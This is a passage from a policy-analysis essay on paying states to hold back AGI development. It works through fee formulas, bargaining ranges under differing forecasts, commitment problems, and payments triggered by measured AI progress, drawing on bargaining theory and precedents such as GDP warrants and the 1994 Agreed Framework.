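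### What the risk of collapse adds to the yearly fee

If a deal is certain to last, a yearly fee of r × P is equivalent to a lump sum of P, the state's reservation price. If the deal might collapse, the state also has to consider what share, k, of its original chance at AGI would survive. This share ranges from 0, where the chance is gone, to 1, where the state can resume as though nothing had happened.

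Each year, the state needs a return of rP on the chance it has given up. It also faces a probability h of a collapse that destroys (1 − k)P of that chance, which is an expected loss of h(1 − k)P. The fee has to cover both:

fee = (r + h(1 − k)) × P.

This assumes that AGI can't arrive while the agreement holds and that the fee stops when the agreement collapses. The illustrative fees below use a discount rate of 3%, a breakdown rate of 7% and a median AGI timeline of ten years at signing.

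| What the state has left after a collapse | Leading state's yearly fee | Latecomer's yearly fee |
|---|---|---|
| Everything it had at signing (k = 1) | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| Nothing (k = 0) | 7.0 | 4.2 |
| Its chance at AGI, but with a two-year median | 0.5 | 3.3 |

The risk of collapse more than triples the fee if k is 0 and adds nothing if k is 1. For a latecomer, k is likely in between. If its catch-up time doubled to ten years, as in the earlier example, k would be about 0.6 and the fee 2.4. If the agreement collapsed because a rival had been developing AI in secret, k could be close to 0.

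The last row shows what would happen if chips and algorithms improved so much during the agreement that AGI was near when it collapsed. The value of the leading state's chance at AGI would have risen from 70 units to 92, so k would be 1.3 and a small fee would satisfy it. The value of the latecomer's chance would have fallen from 42 units to 14, because it would no longer have time to catch up. The latecomer would want a fee about six times as high as the leading state's, although the latecomer's reservation price at signing was lower. Continued technical progress under an agreement is therefore a much bigger problem for latecomers than for leading states, and a latecomer has good reason to insist on limits to research as well as training.

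A higher fee costs the payer less than it appears to. At a 3% discount rate, paying 4.2 units a year forever would cost 140 units today, but if the payments stop when the agreement collapses and the breakdown rate is 7%, the expected cost is 42. By the same calculation, a latecomer with a k of 1 should accept a lump sum of about 13 units, since it will probably get its chance at AGI back. But it could then cause the collapse itself and keep the money, whereas with a yearly fee it would lose the remaining payments.

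Negotiators can influence both h and k, but measures that improve one may worsen the other. The MIRI draft lets members keep their AI chips under supervision, which leaves them much of their original chance and keeps the fee low, but a member could also resume development quickly. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this and estimate that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if members dismantled both the chips and the factories that make them.

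Suppose a leading state would have a k of 1 and a breakdown rate of 7% if it kept its chips, and a k of 0 and a breakdown rate of 3% if it dismantled them. Dismantling them would double the fee from 2.1 to 4.2 units a year and extend the agreement's average duration from 14 years to 33.

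## Bargaining when forecasts differ or change after signing

A deal needs a payer willing to give at least the state's reservation price, and the bargaining range is the set of payments both sides would accept. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, illustrates this with a house whose owner would accept as little as £50,000 and whose buyer would pay up to £70,000. If the housing market then picks up, the owner wants at least £80,000 and the buyer would pay at most £75,000. The bargaining range has closed because the owner's minimum has risen more than the buyer's maximum.

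News about AGI can also move both ends of the bargaining range. Suppose a payer would lose 120 units on the day a leading state got AGI, and the leading state's restraint would prevent that loss. The payer discounts the loss over the same uncertain wait, just as the leading state discounts its prize, so the payer's highest offer is 120 × λ / (λ + r). If both sides expect AGI in about ten years and discount at 3%, the leading state would accept no less than 70 units and the payer would offer at most 84.

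If both sides share a forecast and discount rate, changing the AGI date alone can't eliminate this bargaining range. An earlier date raises the present values of the payer's loss of 120 units and the seller's prize of 100 in the same proportion, so the loss stays larger. For the same reason, if the payer would lose only 80 units, no shared forecast could produce a deal.

### When the two sides expect different dates

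Disagreement about when AGI will arrive can create a range of prices that both sides would accept, or remove one. If a leading state expects AGI in 25 years, it wants 48 units for restraint. A payer who fears AGI in two years and has 120 units to lose would give up to 110, and one with only 80 to lose would give up to 74. If instead the state expects AGI in two years and the payer expects it in 25, the state wants 92 and the payer with 120 to lose offers at most 58, so they can't agree on a price.

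For a latecomer the effect is nearly the opposite. A payer who expects AGI in two years thinks a state five years behind will probably never reach it, and would pay at most 17 units for its restraint. A latecomer that expects AGI in ten years wants 42. So the most alarmed governments may offer the least for a latecomer's restraint, although they might still pay for something else, such as a promise not to host other countries' data centres.

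Neither side can see the other's forecast, and both have reasons to hide their own. The leading state gains by claiming that AGI is close, while the state paying it for restraint gains by claiming that AGI is far away. When bargainers have private information like this, a higher offer is more likely to be accepted but leaves less for the side making it, as Powell (2006) describes in *War as a Commitment Problem*.

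The earlier guess gave Beijing a 30% chance of expecting AGI within about two years, which would put its price at 92, and a 70% chance of expecting it in about 25 years, which would put its price at 48. A payer willing to pay up to 110 could offer 92 and be sure of gaining 18 units. Offering 48 would give it a 70% chance of gaining 62, or about 43 on average. A payer who cares only about the average gain would therefore offer 48 and accept a 30% risk of refusal, even though an offer of 92 would secure a deal.

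### Two rivals who each expect to win

Suppose two rivals both expect AGI in about two years, and the winner will get 100 units and the loser nothing. One considers paying the other to drop out. If they agree on the odds of each winning, the most the first would pay equals the least the second would accept, whatever those odds are. Any saving from ending the race then creates a range of payments acceptable to both.

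But if each rival gives itself a 75% chance of winning, the one that would drop out wants 69 units to do so. The other thinks the deal would raise its chance only from 75% to 100%, which is worth 23 units to it. They could agree only if ending the race saved them more than 46 units between them. If a catastrophe would cost each of them 500 units, lowering its risk by five percentage points would save them 50 units in total, which is enough.

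Ali (2006) describes an extreme version with two rounds of bargaining. Each party is certain it will make the offer in the last round and take everything. Both therefore demand nearly the whole amount today, so they can't agree.

This result depends on the bargaining being short. Ali also reports Yildiz's proof that two equally optimistic parties agree immediately if the bargaining can go on long enough and their optimism lasts, because neither gains much by waiting if the other side will be just as stubborn tomorrow. This is only partly reassuring for AI. Yildiz's parties are optimistic about their bargaining power, and they always have something to divide. Rivals who are optimistic about winning a race expect to do well without a deal, which can leave nothing to divide.

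Optimists also wait if they expect new evidence to prove them right. *Waiting to Persuade* (Yildiz, 2004) shows that this can delay agreement for a very long time if the parties are patient enough. Two governments could easily delay a deal in this way if each expects the next generation of models to confirm its lead.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) offers a reason to expect a bargaining range anyway. A race to superintelligence makes strategic sense only if the winner gets a decisive military advantage, and in that case the risks of war, loss of control and political breakdown at home are also highest. Both the United States and China should then prefer that nobody builds it. The argument is sound but limited, because the range depends on what governments believe, and a government can believe in the advantage while dismissing the danger.

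### Testing the example with a shorter forecast

Suppose a group of payers agrees to pay the leading state and the latecomer their reservation prices, when the median forecast for AGI is ten years away and the discount rate is 3%. The median then falls to two years. (Under an agreement that stops everyone, the median is how long each state would expect to wait for AGI if the agreement ended.) The leading state's price rises from 70 to 92, and the latecomer's falls from 42 to 14. The leading state now feels underpaid, and the payers feel they have overpaid the latecomer.

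If the payers promised yearly fees, and everyone expects the deal to last, the leading state receives 2.1 units a year and now wants 2.8. The latecomer receives 1.3 for restraint that is now worth 0.4. Moving money from the latecomer to the leading state would more than cover the increase, since their combined price has fallen from 112 to 106. But the latecomer has a signed promise of 1.3 and no reason to give it up, so the payers would probably have to find the extra money elsewhere.

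A longer forecast causes less trouble. If the median forecast rises from 10 to 25 years, the leading state's price falls to 48 and the latecomer's to 36. The payers may regret both deals, but neither state has a new reason to leave.

Whether both sides revise their forecasts matters even more. In the table, both sides start with a ten-year median, then one or both move to two years. The payer would again lose 120 units if the state got AGI.

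| Who now expects AGI in two years | Leading state: price and highest offer | Latecomer: price and highest offer |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 70 and 84 | 42 and 51 |
| Only the state that accepted restraint | 92 and 84, no range | 14 and 51 |
| Only the payer | 70 and 110 | 42 and 17, no range |
| Both | 92 and 110 | 14 and 17 |

Both breakdowns happen because only one side has revised its forecast. Sharing evidence about AI progress could therefore save a deal without changing the payments, although a leading state that shares what it knows also tells its payer how much more it could demand. One-sided revisions are quite likely under an agreement because each government sees its own companies' work first.

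### How patience divides the range

The range limits the payment but does not determine the exact amount. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982), two players take turns proposing how to divide something, and either can refuse an offer and make a counter-offer. Both lose from delay, so each will accept an offer that is as good as waiting to make its own. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) shows that when offers follow each other quickly, a player's share is the other player's discount rate divided by the sum of the two rates.

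With discount rates of 3% and 10%, the patient side gets 10/13, or 77%, and the impatient side gets 23%. At that split, each side would lose the same amount from a year's delay, because 3% of 77 and 10% of 23 are both 2.3. If the patient side's share were any smaller, it would lose less than its rival by waiting and could hold out for more.

Impatience therefore lowers both a seller's reservation price and its share of the bargaining range above that price. With a ten-year median, a leading state that discounts at 3%, like its payer, would settle at 77 units, the middle of the range from 70 to 84. If the state's discount rate were 10% and the payer's stayed at 3%, its reservation price would fall to 41 and it would get only 23% of the range above that, so it would settle at about 51. The leader from the earlier example, with a 15% yearly chance of losing office, would accept about 36 units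 for something worth 70 to the state.

Muthoo notes that poorer countries are usually more impatient, which helps richer countries get better terms in trade talks. Latecomers negotiating with the United States or China would probably face the same disadvantage. In the model of Binmore and colleagues, a fixed competing offer helps a party only if it beats what that party would get by continuing to bargain. The seller that expected 51 would gain nothing from a competing offer of 45, but could use an offer of 60 to get 60.

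Continuing to develop AI during the talks is more useful because the developer benefits every day that the two sides disagree, like the owner who lives in her house while she haggles over its price.

### Why patience can delay a deal

The players in Rubinstein's model know each other's preferences and agree immediately. Governments often negotiate for years, and patience may be part of the reason. Fearon (1998) argues in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that valuing the future makes an agreement easier to enforce but harder to reach.

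Fearon's model has two stages. The states first choose between two deals, and each holds out for the one it prefers. They then have to keep the deal, although either could cheat and gain until the other noticed. A state that values the future highly is less tempted to cheat, because it would lose many years of cooperation. But it also has more reason to hold out, since better terms would benefit it for all those years and a short delay does it little harm.

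In one of Fearon's examples, the better deal is worth 1 unit a year to a state, the worse deal is worth nothing, and each state loses 5 units a year while there is no deal. At a discount rate of 10%, the standoff in the model's slowest outcome lasts a year on average, with a 63% chance of ending within a year. At 3%, the same formula gives an average of 3.3 years and a 26% chance of ending within a year.

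If everything at stake in the agreement disappears when AGI arrives, the arrival rate adds to the discount rate, so expecting AGI sooner has the same effect as being less patient. The next table applies this to Fearon's example, assuming that a side that cheats gains 10 units a year until its rival notices, and that cooperation then ends for good.

| Expected arrival of AGI | Combined rate | Average standoff | Longest a breach can go unnoticed without making cheating worthwhile |
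|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 3% | 3.3 years | 13.5 years |
| Ten-year median | 9.9% | 1 year | 4.1 years |
| Two-year median | 38% | 3 months | 1.1 years |

A government that expects AGI soon should therefore settle faster but needs much quicker inspections. The table leaves out the shared danger of a race, which can make restraint easier to keep as AGI approaches, as in the RAND game. It also assumes that the victim can retaliate after discovering a breach. Fearon points out that this assumption may not hold in civil wars, where a faction that seizes power can weaken its opponents permanently. Secretly building AGI could have the same effect, so the table probably allows too much time for detection.

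The model also predicts that lopsided deals are harder to enforce, because the side with the worse terms has less to lose by cheating. A payer with a strong bargaining position may therefore benefit from paying more than the minimum the other side would accept.

Fearon's historical evidence is suggestive. In 1955 John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military production indefinitely, so the United States should not give up its bargaining power for little in return. He thought the arms race was costly but expected the Soviet Union to back down first. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, the main concessions came just before the American government's authority to negotiate expired in 1967. In the later Uruguay Round, negotiators let similar deadlines pass while the United States and Europe each waited for the other to concede on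 farm subsidies.

These cases show states holding out, but Fearon says he could not systematically test whether more patient states hold out longer. His basic model also allows only two deals. If states can divide the benefits in many ways, some models predict immediate agreement and others long delays. Money is easy to divide, so arguments over the size of a payment should cause less delay than arguments over whose data centres to close.

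He adds that states seldom bargain seriously over terms they don't expect to be able to enforce. Instead, they make vague commitments or discuss how to monitor a future deal. The 2026 understandings between Trump and Xi look more like this preliminary stage than like serious bargaining over terms.

### A state whose prospects improve after signing

Suppose a latecomer with a ten-year median timeline accepts payments worth 47 units. New chips and free models then cut its catch-up time from five years to one, which raises its reservation price from 42 to 63. The payer would now pay up to 76, so the two could still agree on a payment between 63 and 76, but the old payment is too low. Even if the latecomer promised never to ask for more, it can now credibly threaten to leave, and both sides could have foreseen this when they signed.

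Powell explains how such a promise can prevent a deal that both sides want. Suppose two states can share an agreement that will produce 3 units a year, worth 100 units today. If either state abandoned it now, each would get 40 and the remaining 20 would be wasted. Both would prefer to keep the agreement and take 50 each. But in a year, one of them will be able to get 70 by leaving.

The rising state can promise its partner 50 units, but next year it will insist on at least 70 of the 100, leaving the partner no more than 30. Even if the rising state also hands over all 3 of this year's units, the partner can count on only about 32 in today's terms, so it does better by abandoning the agreement now and taking its 40.

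In general, the agreement breaks down if

d × M₁(next year) − M₁(now) > B − (M₁(now) + M₂(now)).

B is the total value of the agreement, M₁ and M₂ are what the rising state and its partner could get by leaving, and d is the value today of one unit next year, here 0.97. The left side measures the shift in power (28 in the example), and the right side is the surplus that leaving would destroy (20). If the rising state gained the same 30 units over six years instead of one, each yearly shift would be less than 4 and the agreement could survive, although the terms would have to change every year.

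A state that abandons an agreement could resume development, impose sanctions or attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that states have historically gone to war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. It adds that they might not do so in this case, because policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and the leading AI powers both have nuclear weapons. A return to racing seems much more likely than a war.

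One reply to Powell is to spread the transfers over time. A latecomer that expects its position to improve could accept less in the early years in exchange for payments that rise with its prospects. This helps only if it gives up enough early on to compensate the payer. A state that receives 1 or 2 units a year can't give up more than that without becoming a payer itself.

Escrow, which *Demonstrating Restraint* discusses as a way for the United States to reassure rivals, could also make leaving an agreement more expensive. A state would deposit assets with a third party and get them back only if it kept its promise. Suppose a leading state receives payments worth 70 units under the agreement and its reservation price rises to 92. It would gain 22 by leaving, so a deposit of more than 22 would keep it in. Because the prize is worth 100, the gain could not exceed 30 however close AGI came.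 But a government that now thought the prize was worth 300 could gain as much as 230. Escrow therefore protects a deal much better against a new arrival date than against a new estimate of what AGI is worth. *Demonstrating Restraint* similarly notes that sums that are very large today might look trivial to a country whose economy AI had transformed.

A third-party guarantee would solve the problem if the guarantor could enforce it. Powell compares this to binding arbitration, which saves both sides the cost of a lawsuit only if the loser cannot ignore the result. The United States and China could probably enforce an agreement on most latecomers, but nobody could enforce one on those two. *The Manhattan Trap* goes further and argues that no realistic commitment can change the incentives of states that think their survival is at stake.

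The last reply is to limit the shift itself. A bargain is more likely to survive small, predictable changes than sudden ones. In a model of territorial bargaining that Powell discusses, two states adjust their border peacefully as long as each concession changes the balance of power only slightly. Control of a mountain pass could change the balance suddenly and cause a war, but Powell finds that the change would have to be large. If fighting destroys a fifth of what is at stake, taking the pass would lead to war only if it raised a state's chance of victory by at least 25 percentage points.

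The closest equivalent in AI may be a system that can automate AI research. Negotiators could forbid such a system or ensure that both sides reach it together, as the leading powers do in Plan A. *Demonstrating Restraint* also considers AI systems that lack dangerous abilities or refuse to use them against other countries. Rivals would find this hard to verify, and even a harmless-looking research system might help invent a weapon. Limiting the shift is still the most convincing of these replies for the two leading states, because it doesn't rely on a guarantor or on a deposit large enough to compete with AGI.

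### Signs that a deal is leaving its range

An analyst can work out in advance which forecasts would make a deal unacceptable to one side. If a leading state accepted 77 units, the payment would suit both sides only while their shared median forecast was between about seven and 13 years. Below seven years, the state would want more, and above 13, the payer would offer less. A payment of 47 to the latecomer would suit both sides over a wider range, from about six to 20 years. Both ranges are still narrow compared with how much forecasts have recently moved. One AI Futures forecaster moved his median for full automation of coding about two years earlier in the eight months to August 2026.

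Complaints about the price are weak evidence that a deal is in trouble, because a latecomer selling its restraint gains from complaining even when it is satisfied. Expensive preparations are better evidence, such as building power plants with no obvious customer, rehiring AI researchers or storing chips up to the legal limit. These shorten the time the latecomer would need to catch up, which raises its price. The warning signs from the paying country are late payments and legislators who ask why it is paying a state that could never catch up.

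A growing gap between the two sides' forecasts deserves as much attention as either forecast, since the bargaining range in the example closed when only one side revised its forecast. *Demonstrating Restraint* suggests that regular diplomacy can help a government find out whether its assurances are convincing and whether a rival is considering preventive action. Diplomacy can't fully solve what the paper calls the "type shift" problem, in which a state's intentions change as it becomes more powerful.

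### Fixed terms, scheduled reviews and renegotiation on demand

Fixed terms give nobody a formal opportunity to reopen the deal, so payments are predictable and small changes in the forecast do no harm. But if the terms will apply for decades, the first negotiation is harder because each side has more to gain by holding out. After a large forecast revision, a state that wants better terms has no legal way to ask for them, so its main leverage is a threat to leave.

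Renegotiation on demand responds fastest to new information but encourages threats. Fearon describes how the United States threatened its trading partners with new tariffs unless they gave its exports better access. If any member could reopen an AI agreement at will, the leading state would do so when the median fell, the latecomer when its catch-up time fell, and the payers when either price dropped. Each would also have a reason to strengthen its bargaining position first, perhaps by preparing to resume development.

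A scheduled review limits these demands to known dates, but negotiators tend to wait until the last minute. Simsek and Yildiz (2014), in *Durability, Deadline, and Election Effects in Bargaining*, show that optimism about future bargaining power can cause such delays before deadlines and elections. Shortly before an American election would therefore be a bad time for a review. Shortly before the results of an important AI evaluation would also be a bad time, since each side might wait for results that supported its forecast.

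For AI restraint, yearly reviews seem better than less or more frequent ones, because forecasts can change a great deal in a year but few governments could renegotiate every month. If a review ends without agreement, the existing terms should stay in force until the next one. Otherwise any state that wanted to leave could do so by refusing to agree.

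## Tying payments to measured AI progress

Negotiators can avoid some renegotiation by agreeing in advance how payments will change. The size or date of a milestone-contingent payment depends on measured AI progress. In the running example, a clause could raise the leading state's yearly fee from 2.1 units to 2.5 if the median time to AGI fell from ten years to five, and to 2.8 if it fell to two. The same clause would lower the latecomer's fee from 1.3 units to 1.1 and then to 0.4. The latecomer might accept a falling fee if a security guarantee, which it values more as AGI approaches, gradually replaced the money.

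The clause needs to refer to something both sides can observe. It cannot refer to the median forecast, because each side has its own forecast and a reason to misreport it.

### A bet that is easy to agree and hard to keep

Suppose the buyer of restraint thinks AGI has a 60% chance of arriving by a set date, and the seller thinks the chance is 20%. Under a promise to pay 100 units if AGI has not arrived by then, the buyer expects to pay 40 and the seller expects to receive 80, ignoring discounting. Each side thinks the terms favor it, so they should agree quickly. Under a promise to pay 100 if AGI has arrived, the buyer expects to pay 60 and the seller expects to receive only 20.

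The buyer will prefer the first promise. But if AGI hasn't arrived, the seller has given up nothing so far. If AGI has arrived, the seller has given up a prize of 100 units and gets no payment, so this is when it will most regret its restraint.

At signing, the seller values its chance at AGI at 20 units, which is 20% of 100. Each contract in the table is also worth 20 units to the seller.

| Contract | Paid if no AGI | Paid if AGI | Expected cost to buyer | Seller's shortfall if AGI arrives |
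|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet against AGI | 25 | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| Same payment either way | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| Mixed | 12.5 | 50 | 35 | 50 |
| Payment on arrival only | 0 | 100 | 60 | 0 |

If the buyer would lose 120 units from the seller having AGI, as in the earlier example, restraint is worth 72 units to the buyer, which can afford any of the four contracts. The mixed contract costs 25 units more than the bet, which is worth paying if it prevents a breach that would otherwise be more than 35% likely once AGI was close. Payment on arrival costs 50 units more than the bet, so the breach it prevents would have to be more than 69% likely. The mixed contract seems the better compromise unless the seller is very likely to renege.

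Payment on arrival is much more attractive when the seller thinks AGI is more likely than the buyer does. If the seller puts the chance of AGI at 60% and the buyer puts it at 20%, the seller wants 60 units at signing and the buyer would pay at most 24, so they cannot agree on a price. A promise of 110 on arrival has an expected value of 66 to the seller and an expected cost of 22 to the buyer. This promise suits both sides whatever their forecasts, because if AGI arrives, the seller would want at least 100 and the buyer would pay up to 120.

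The contracts also change each side's incentives. A seller that is paid only if AGI hasn't arrived by the deadline has a reason to help slow AI everywhere, but its buyer saves money if anyone builds AGI before then. If the seller is instead paid when AGI arrives, both incentives reverse.

All of this assumes that AGI could still arrive somewhere. If an agreement stopped everyone from building it, the bet would be certain to pay out and the promise to pay on arrival would be worthless. The parties would have to settle the contract on whether somebody could have built AGI by then, which is much harder to establish.

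### Choosing the measure

The best-known measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year.

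They also report that progress is getting harder to measure. One reason is that models are outgrowing the tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned since May that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on the older task set. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon. At the November rate, models would take about 13 months to get from the bottom of that interval to the top.

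Longer tasks would help, but timing people on them is expensive. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the task set METR expanded in January had human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and that METR estimated the rest. The LessWrong post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than $1 million. Governments trading restraint could afford that, so cost alone doesn't rule out the index.

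A problem that is harder to solve is that much important work has no automatic test. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff judged none of them useful. Newer models have moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" on this task within a year, but METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

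Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those OpenAI observes in its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. If he is right, a payment due when AI can do a month of real work could fall due a year and a half too early even if AI improves as fast at real work as it does on benchmarks, and he thinks it improves more slowly.

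A state with money at stake could also manipulate the index. METR publishes time horizons only for public models, and not for all of those, so a developer could delay a payment by keeping its best model private. Failing easy tasks can even raise a model's score. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) recalculates the result for Opus 4.6 as if the model had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. This lowers its time horizon from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve becomes steeper.

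METR's time horizon would work best as a payment index if the seller stopped AI development and other countries continued. If every country stopped, METR would have no new frontier models to test, so the index would not change even as chips and algorithms kept improving.

**Training compute.** Inspectors would collect training compute figures anyway, but the MIRI draft caps legal training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP, so the largest legal run would stay at or below that level however close AGI came. A developer could also keep the measured figure low by splitting one run into several or spending more computation on using a model after training. A fixed compute trigger would also tend to come too late, because a given amount of computation achieves more each year.

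**AI companies' revenue.** Auditors check revenue, but AI companies can raise it by buying from each other. Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026 (Prior, 2026, *Microsoft Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*), which Corden (2026) puts at about 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*. An index that added up the two companies' sales would count some money twice. Revenue could also rise too late to signal AGI, because a developer that used its AGI only for research would earn nothing from it at first. Under a halt, sales of existing models could keep growing for years without bringing AGI any closer.

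Developers can train for a particular benchmark, and the best models eventually get nearly everything right. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks on one scale, which makes it easier to replace a saturated test without starting again. But the index still depends on which skills developers choose to improve. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, which laboratories have targeted and where computers can check the answers. A halt would stop most progress on the index, although scores might still rise as people found better ways to use existing models.

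An expert panel can consider evidence that no test captures, including whether somebody could have built AGI without the agreement. But it is slow, and whoever appoints its members can influence the result.

The best-known contract with an AGI trigger is between OpenAI and Microsoft. The original clause was vague, and only OpenAI could invoke it, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft says once AGI is declared by OpenAI it will be verified*. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that the companies had agreed to have an independent expert panel verify any declaration of AGI. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI won't sever its ties with Microsoft even after declaring AGI*. A later verdict would therefore benefit Microsoft at OpenAI's expense.

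Six months later, Microsoft and OpenAI stopped tying payments to AI progress. Willison (2026) quotes the new terms, under which payments run through 2030, subject to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The companies changed much else at the same time, including Microsoft's exclusive licence, so this doesn't prove that the panel would have failed. Still, two business partners with good lawyers and courts to rely on preferred a fixed date, and rival governments would have more reason to distrust a panel.

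For a full halt, the best measure is probably the cost of matching an old model kept as a fixed reference. Inspectors could work out this cost every year, using the best methods and chips available to them. It would fall as chips and algorithms improved, and it would track the cost of breaking the agreement. However, it can't show how far away AGI is, and it misses any method that a state has discovered in secret. A panel could use it as the main evidence for a judgement about AGI, which would at least leave less to dispute.

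### Setting the trigger level

If a contract makes its whole payment at one threshold, a small measurement error can cause a large dispute. Suppose a contract pays 50 units when the time horizon reaches 1,000 hours, about half a working year, and the latest reading is 900 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that a plausible systematic error in human task-completion times could move time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The full 50 units would then depend on an 11% difference, which is much smaller than the possible error.

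A sliding scale reduces the problem. If the contract paid 10 units for each of the five doublings from 32 to 1,024 hours, an error of a factor of 2.3 would change the total by about 12 units. The error matters even less for timing, because at the November rate the time horizon grows by that factor in a little over four months. However, the buyer should worry about such fast growth, because models with a 27-hour horizon would reach 1,024 hours in about 19 months.

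Doublings of the time horizon also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that moving from three minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nobody knows how hard the doublings towards 1,000 hours will be, so equal payments per doubling rely on a rough guess that each doubling brings equal progress towards AGI.

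One alternative is to link payments to the doubling time. ErnestScribbler finds that it moves by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis. But when METR changed its tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The doubling time also measures how fast AI is improving, but a seller whose restraint has become more valuable because AGI is close will care mainly about how close it is. A sliding scale based on the level of AI capability seems better, with payments delayed until two consecutive readings confirm that level.

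A payment trigger can respond to the wrong event, as happened with Ukraine's GDP warrants. These securities, which pay creditors more when an economy does well, were issued in a 2015 debt restructuring and promised payments when yearly growth exceeded 3%. Russia's invasion shrank Ukraine's economy by nearly 29% in 2022. The economy grew by about 5% in 2023, and although it was still far below its pre-war size, this growth triggered a payment of more than $500 million, due in 2025. Ukraine did not pay, and later that year it persuaded holders to exchange the warrants for bonds. An AI contract tied to the speed of progress could fail in the same way if a halt broke down for a year and then resumed, because developers catching up would produce very fast growth.

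Catastrophe bonds avoid some disputes by tying payment to a physical measurement. Investors put up money, earn interest, and lose their deposit if a disaster meets the stated conditions. Jamaica's $150 million bond paid the country nothing for the damage from Hurricane Beryl in 2024, because the storm's air pressure did not fall low enough in the zones the bond specified. Insurers call the risk of such a mismatch basis risk, but there was little to litigate. The bond paid in full within weeks of Hurricane Melissa in October 2025.

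A trigger with too many conditions can be met too late. The World Bank's pandemic bonds, issued in 2017, required an outbreak to last 12 weeks and cause at least 20 deaths in a second country, among other tests. They paid nothing for an Ebola epidemic that killed more than 2,000 people, nearly all of them in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. For Covid-19 they paid about $196 million, but only in April 2020, after the disease had spread around the world. An AI contract that required several tests and a unanimous panel could confirm AGI months after it had changed who could threaten whom.

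### Who takes the reading

Argentina's GDP warrants show why the payer should not measure the index that triggers payments. Argentina issued them in 2005 and paid out roughly $10 billion over the following years. In 2014 its statistics office switched to a new base year, which put growth for 2013 at about 3.0%, just under the 3.2% or so that would have triggered another payment. Earlier official figures had indicated almost 5%. Creditors sued, and in 2023 a London court ordered Argentina to pay about €1.3 billion. The new statistics may well have been better than the old ones, but creditors will not trust a payer that updates its own index when the update lets it avoid a payment.

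Revisions are just as likely in AI, even from an honest and independent measurer. When METR changed its tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. In March it corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered recent models' results by up to 20%. Leaving out public tasks would have cut the figure for Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to about seven. A contract should therefore specify the version of the index and how to link new versions to the old one, as statisticians do when they update a price index.

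The measurer also needs access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was unusually thorough, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A buyer in another country would have to take METR's conclusions largely on trust. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) describes a plan for mutual testing that collapsed at the contract stage. The US and Chinese governments would presumably find mutual testing even harder.

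Even with good evidence, people can disagree about whether a developer has crossed a line. Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for AI doubling the speed of progress. In the filing for its share offering, the company said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that METR's report shows Anthropic has already crossed it. (Cotra works at METR but did not work on the report.) METR's estimate of 1.9 times has a wide enough margin of error to support both readings. If 50 units depended on the answer, each side would defend the reading that suited it.

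A treaty body with inspectors from both sides and a neutral chair would be the obvious choice to measure AI progress. The contract should say what happens if the inspectors can't agree. Paying half the disputed amount until a later measurement settles the question would remove much of the gain from obstruction.

### Spacing the payments

The 1994 Agreed Framework between the United States and North Korea is the closest precedent for paying a state in stages to hold back a dangerous technology. North Korea froze its plutonium programme at Yongbyon. In return, it was to get 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year and two light-water reactors, which are less suitable for making weapons, with a target date of 2003. A consortium led by the United States, South Korea and Japan would deliver the key nuclear components only after North Korea fully complied with its inspection obligations. North Korea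 would finish dismantling its old reactors when the new ones were complete.

This order gave each side something to withhold at every stage, and the plutonium freeze lasted about eight years. But Congress was reluctant to pay for the oil, which often arrived late, and builders did not pour the first concrete for the reactors until August 2002. That October, American officials said North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium-enrichment programme, which North Korea later denied. The consortium stopped the oil shipments in November. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, restarted its reactor, and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

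The Framework tied payments to North Korea's conduct rather than to outside progress, so it was not fully a milestone-contingent contract, but it is still a useful guide to timing. A large reward promised far in the future can be delayed until the recipient stops believing it will come, while regular deliveries give the payer something to withhold if it suspects a breach. The payer's own legislature can also delay payments, which the recipient may treat as a breach. A buyer of AI restraint could reduce this risk by setting aside several years of payments at signing.

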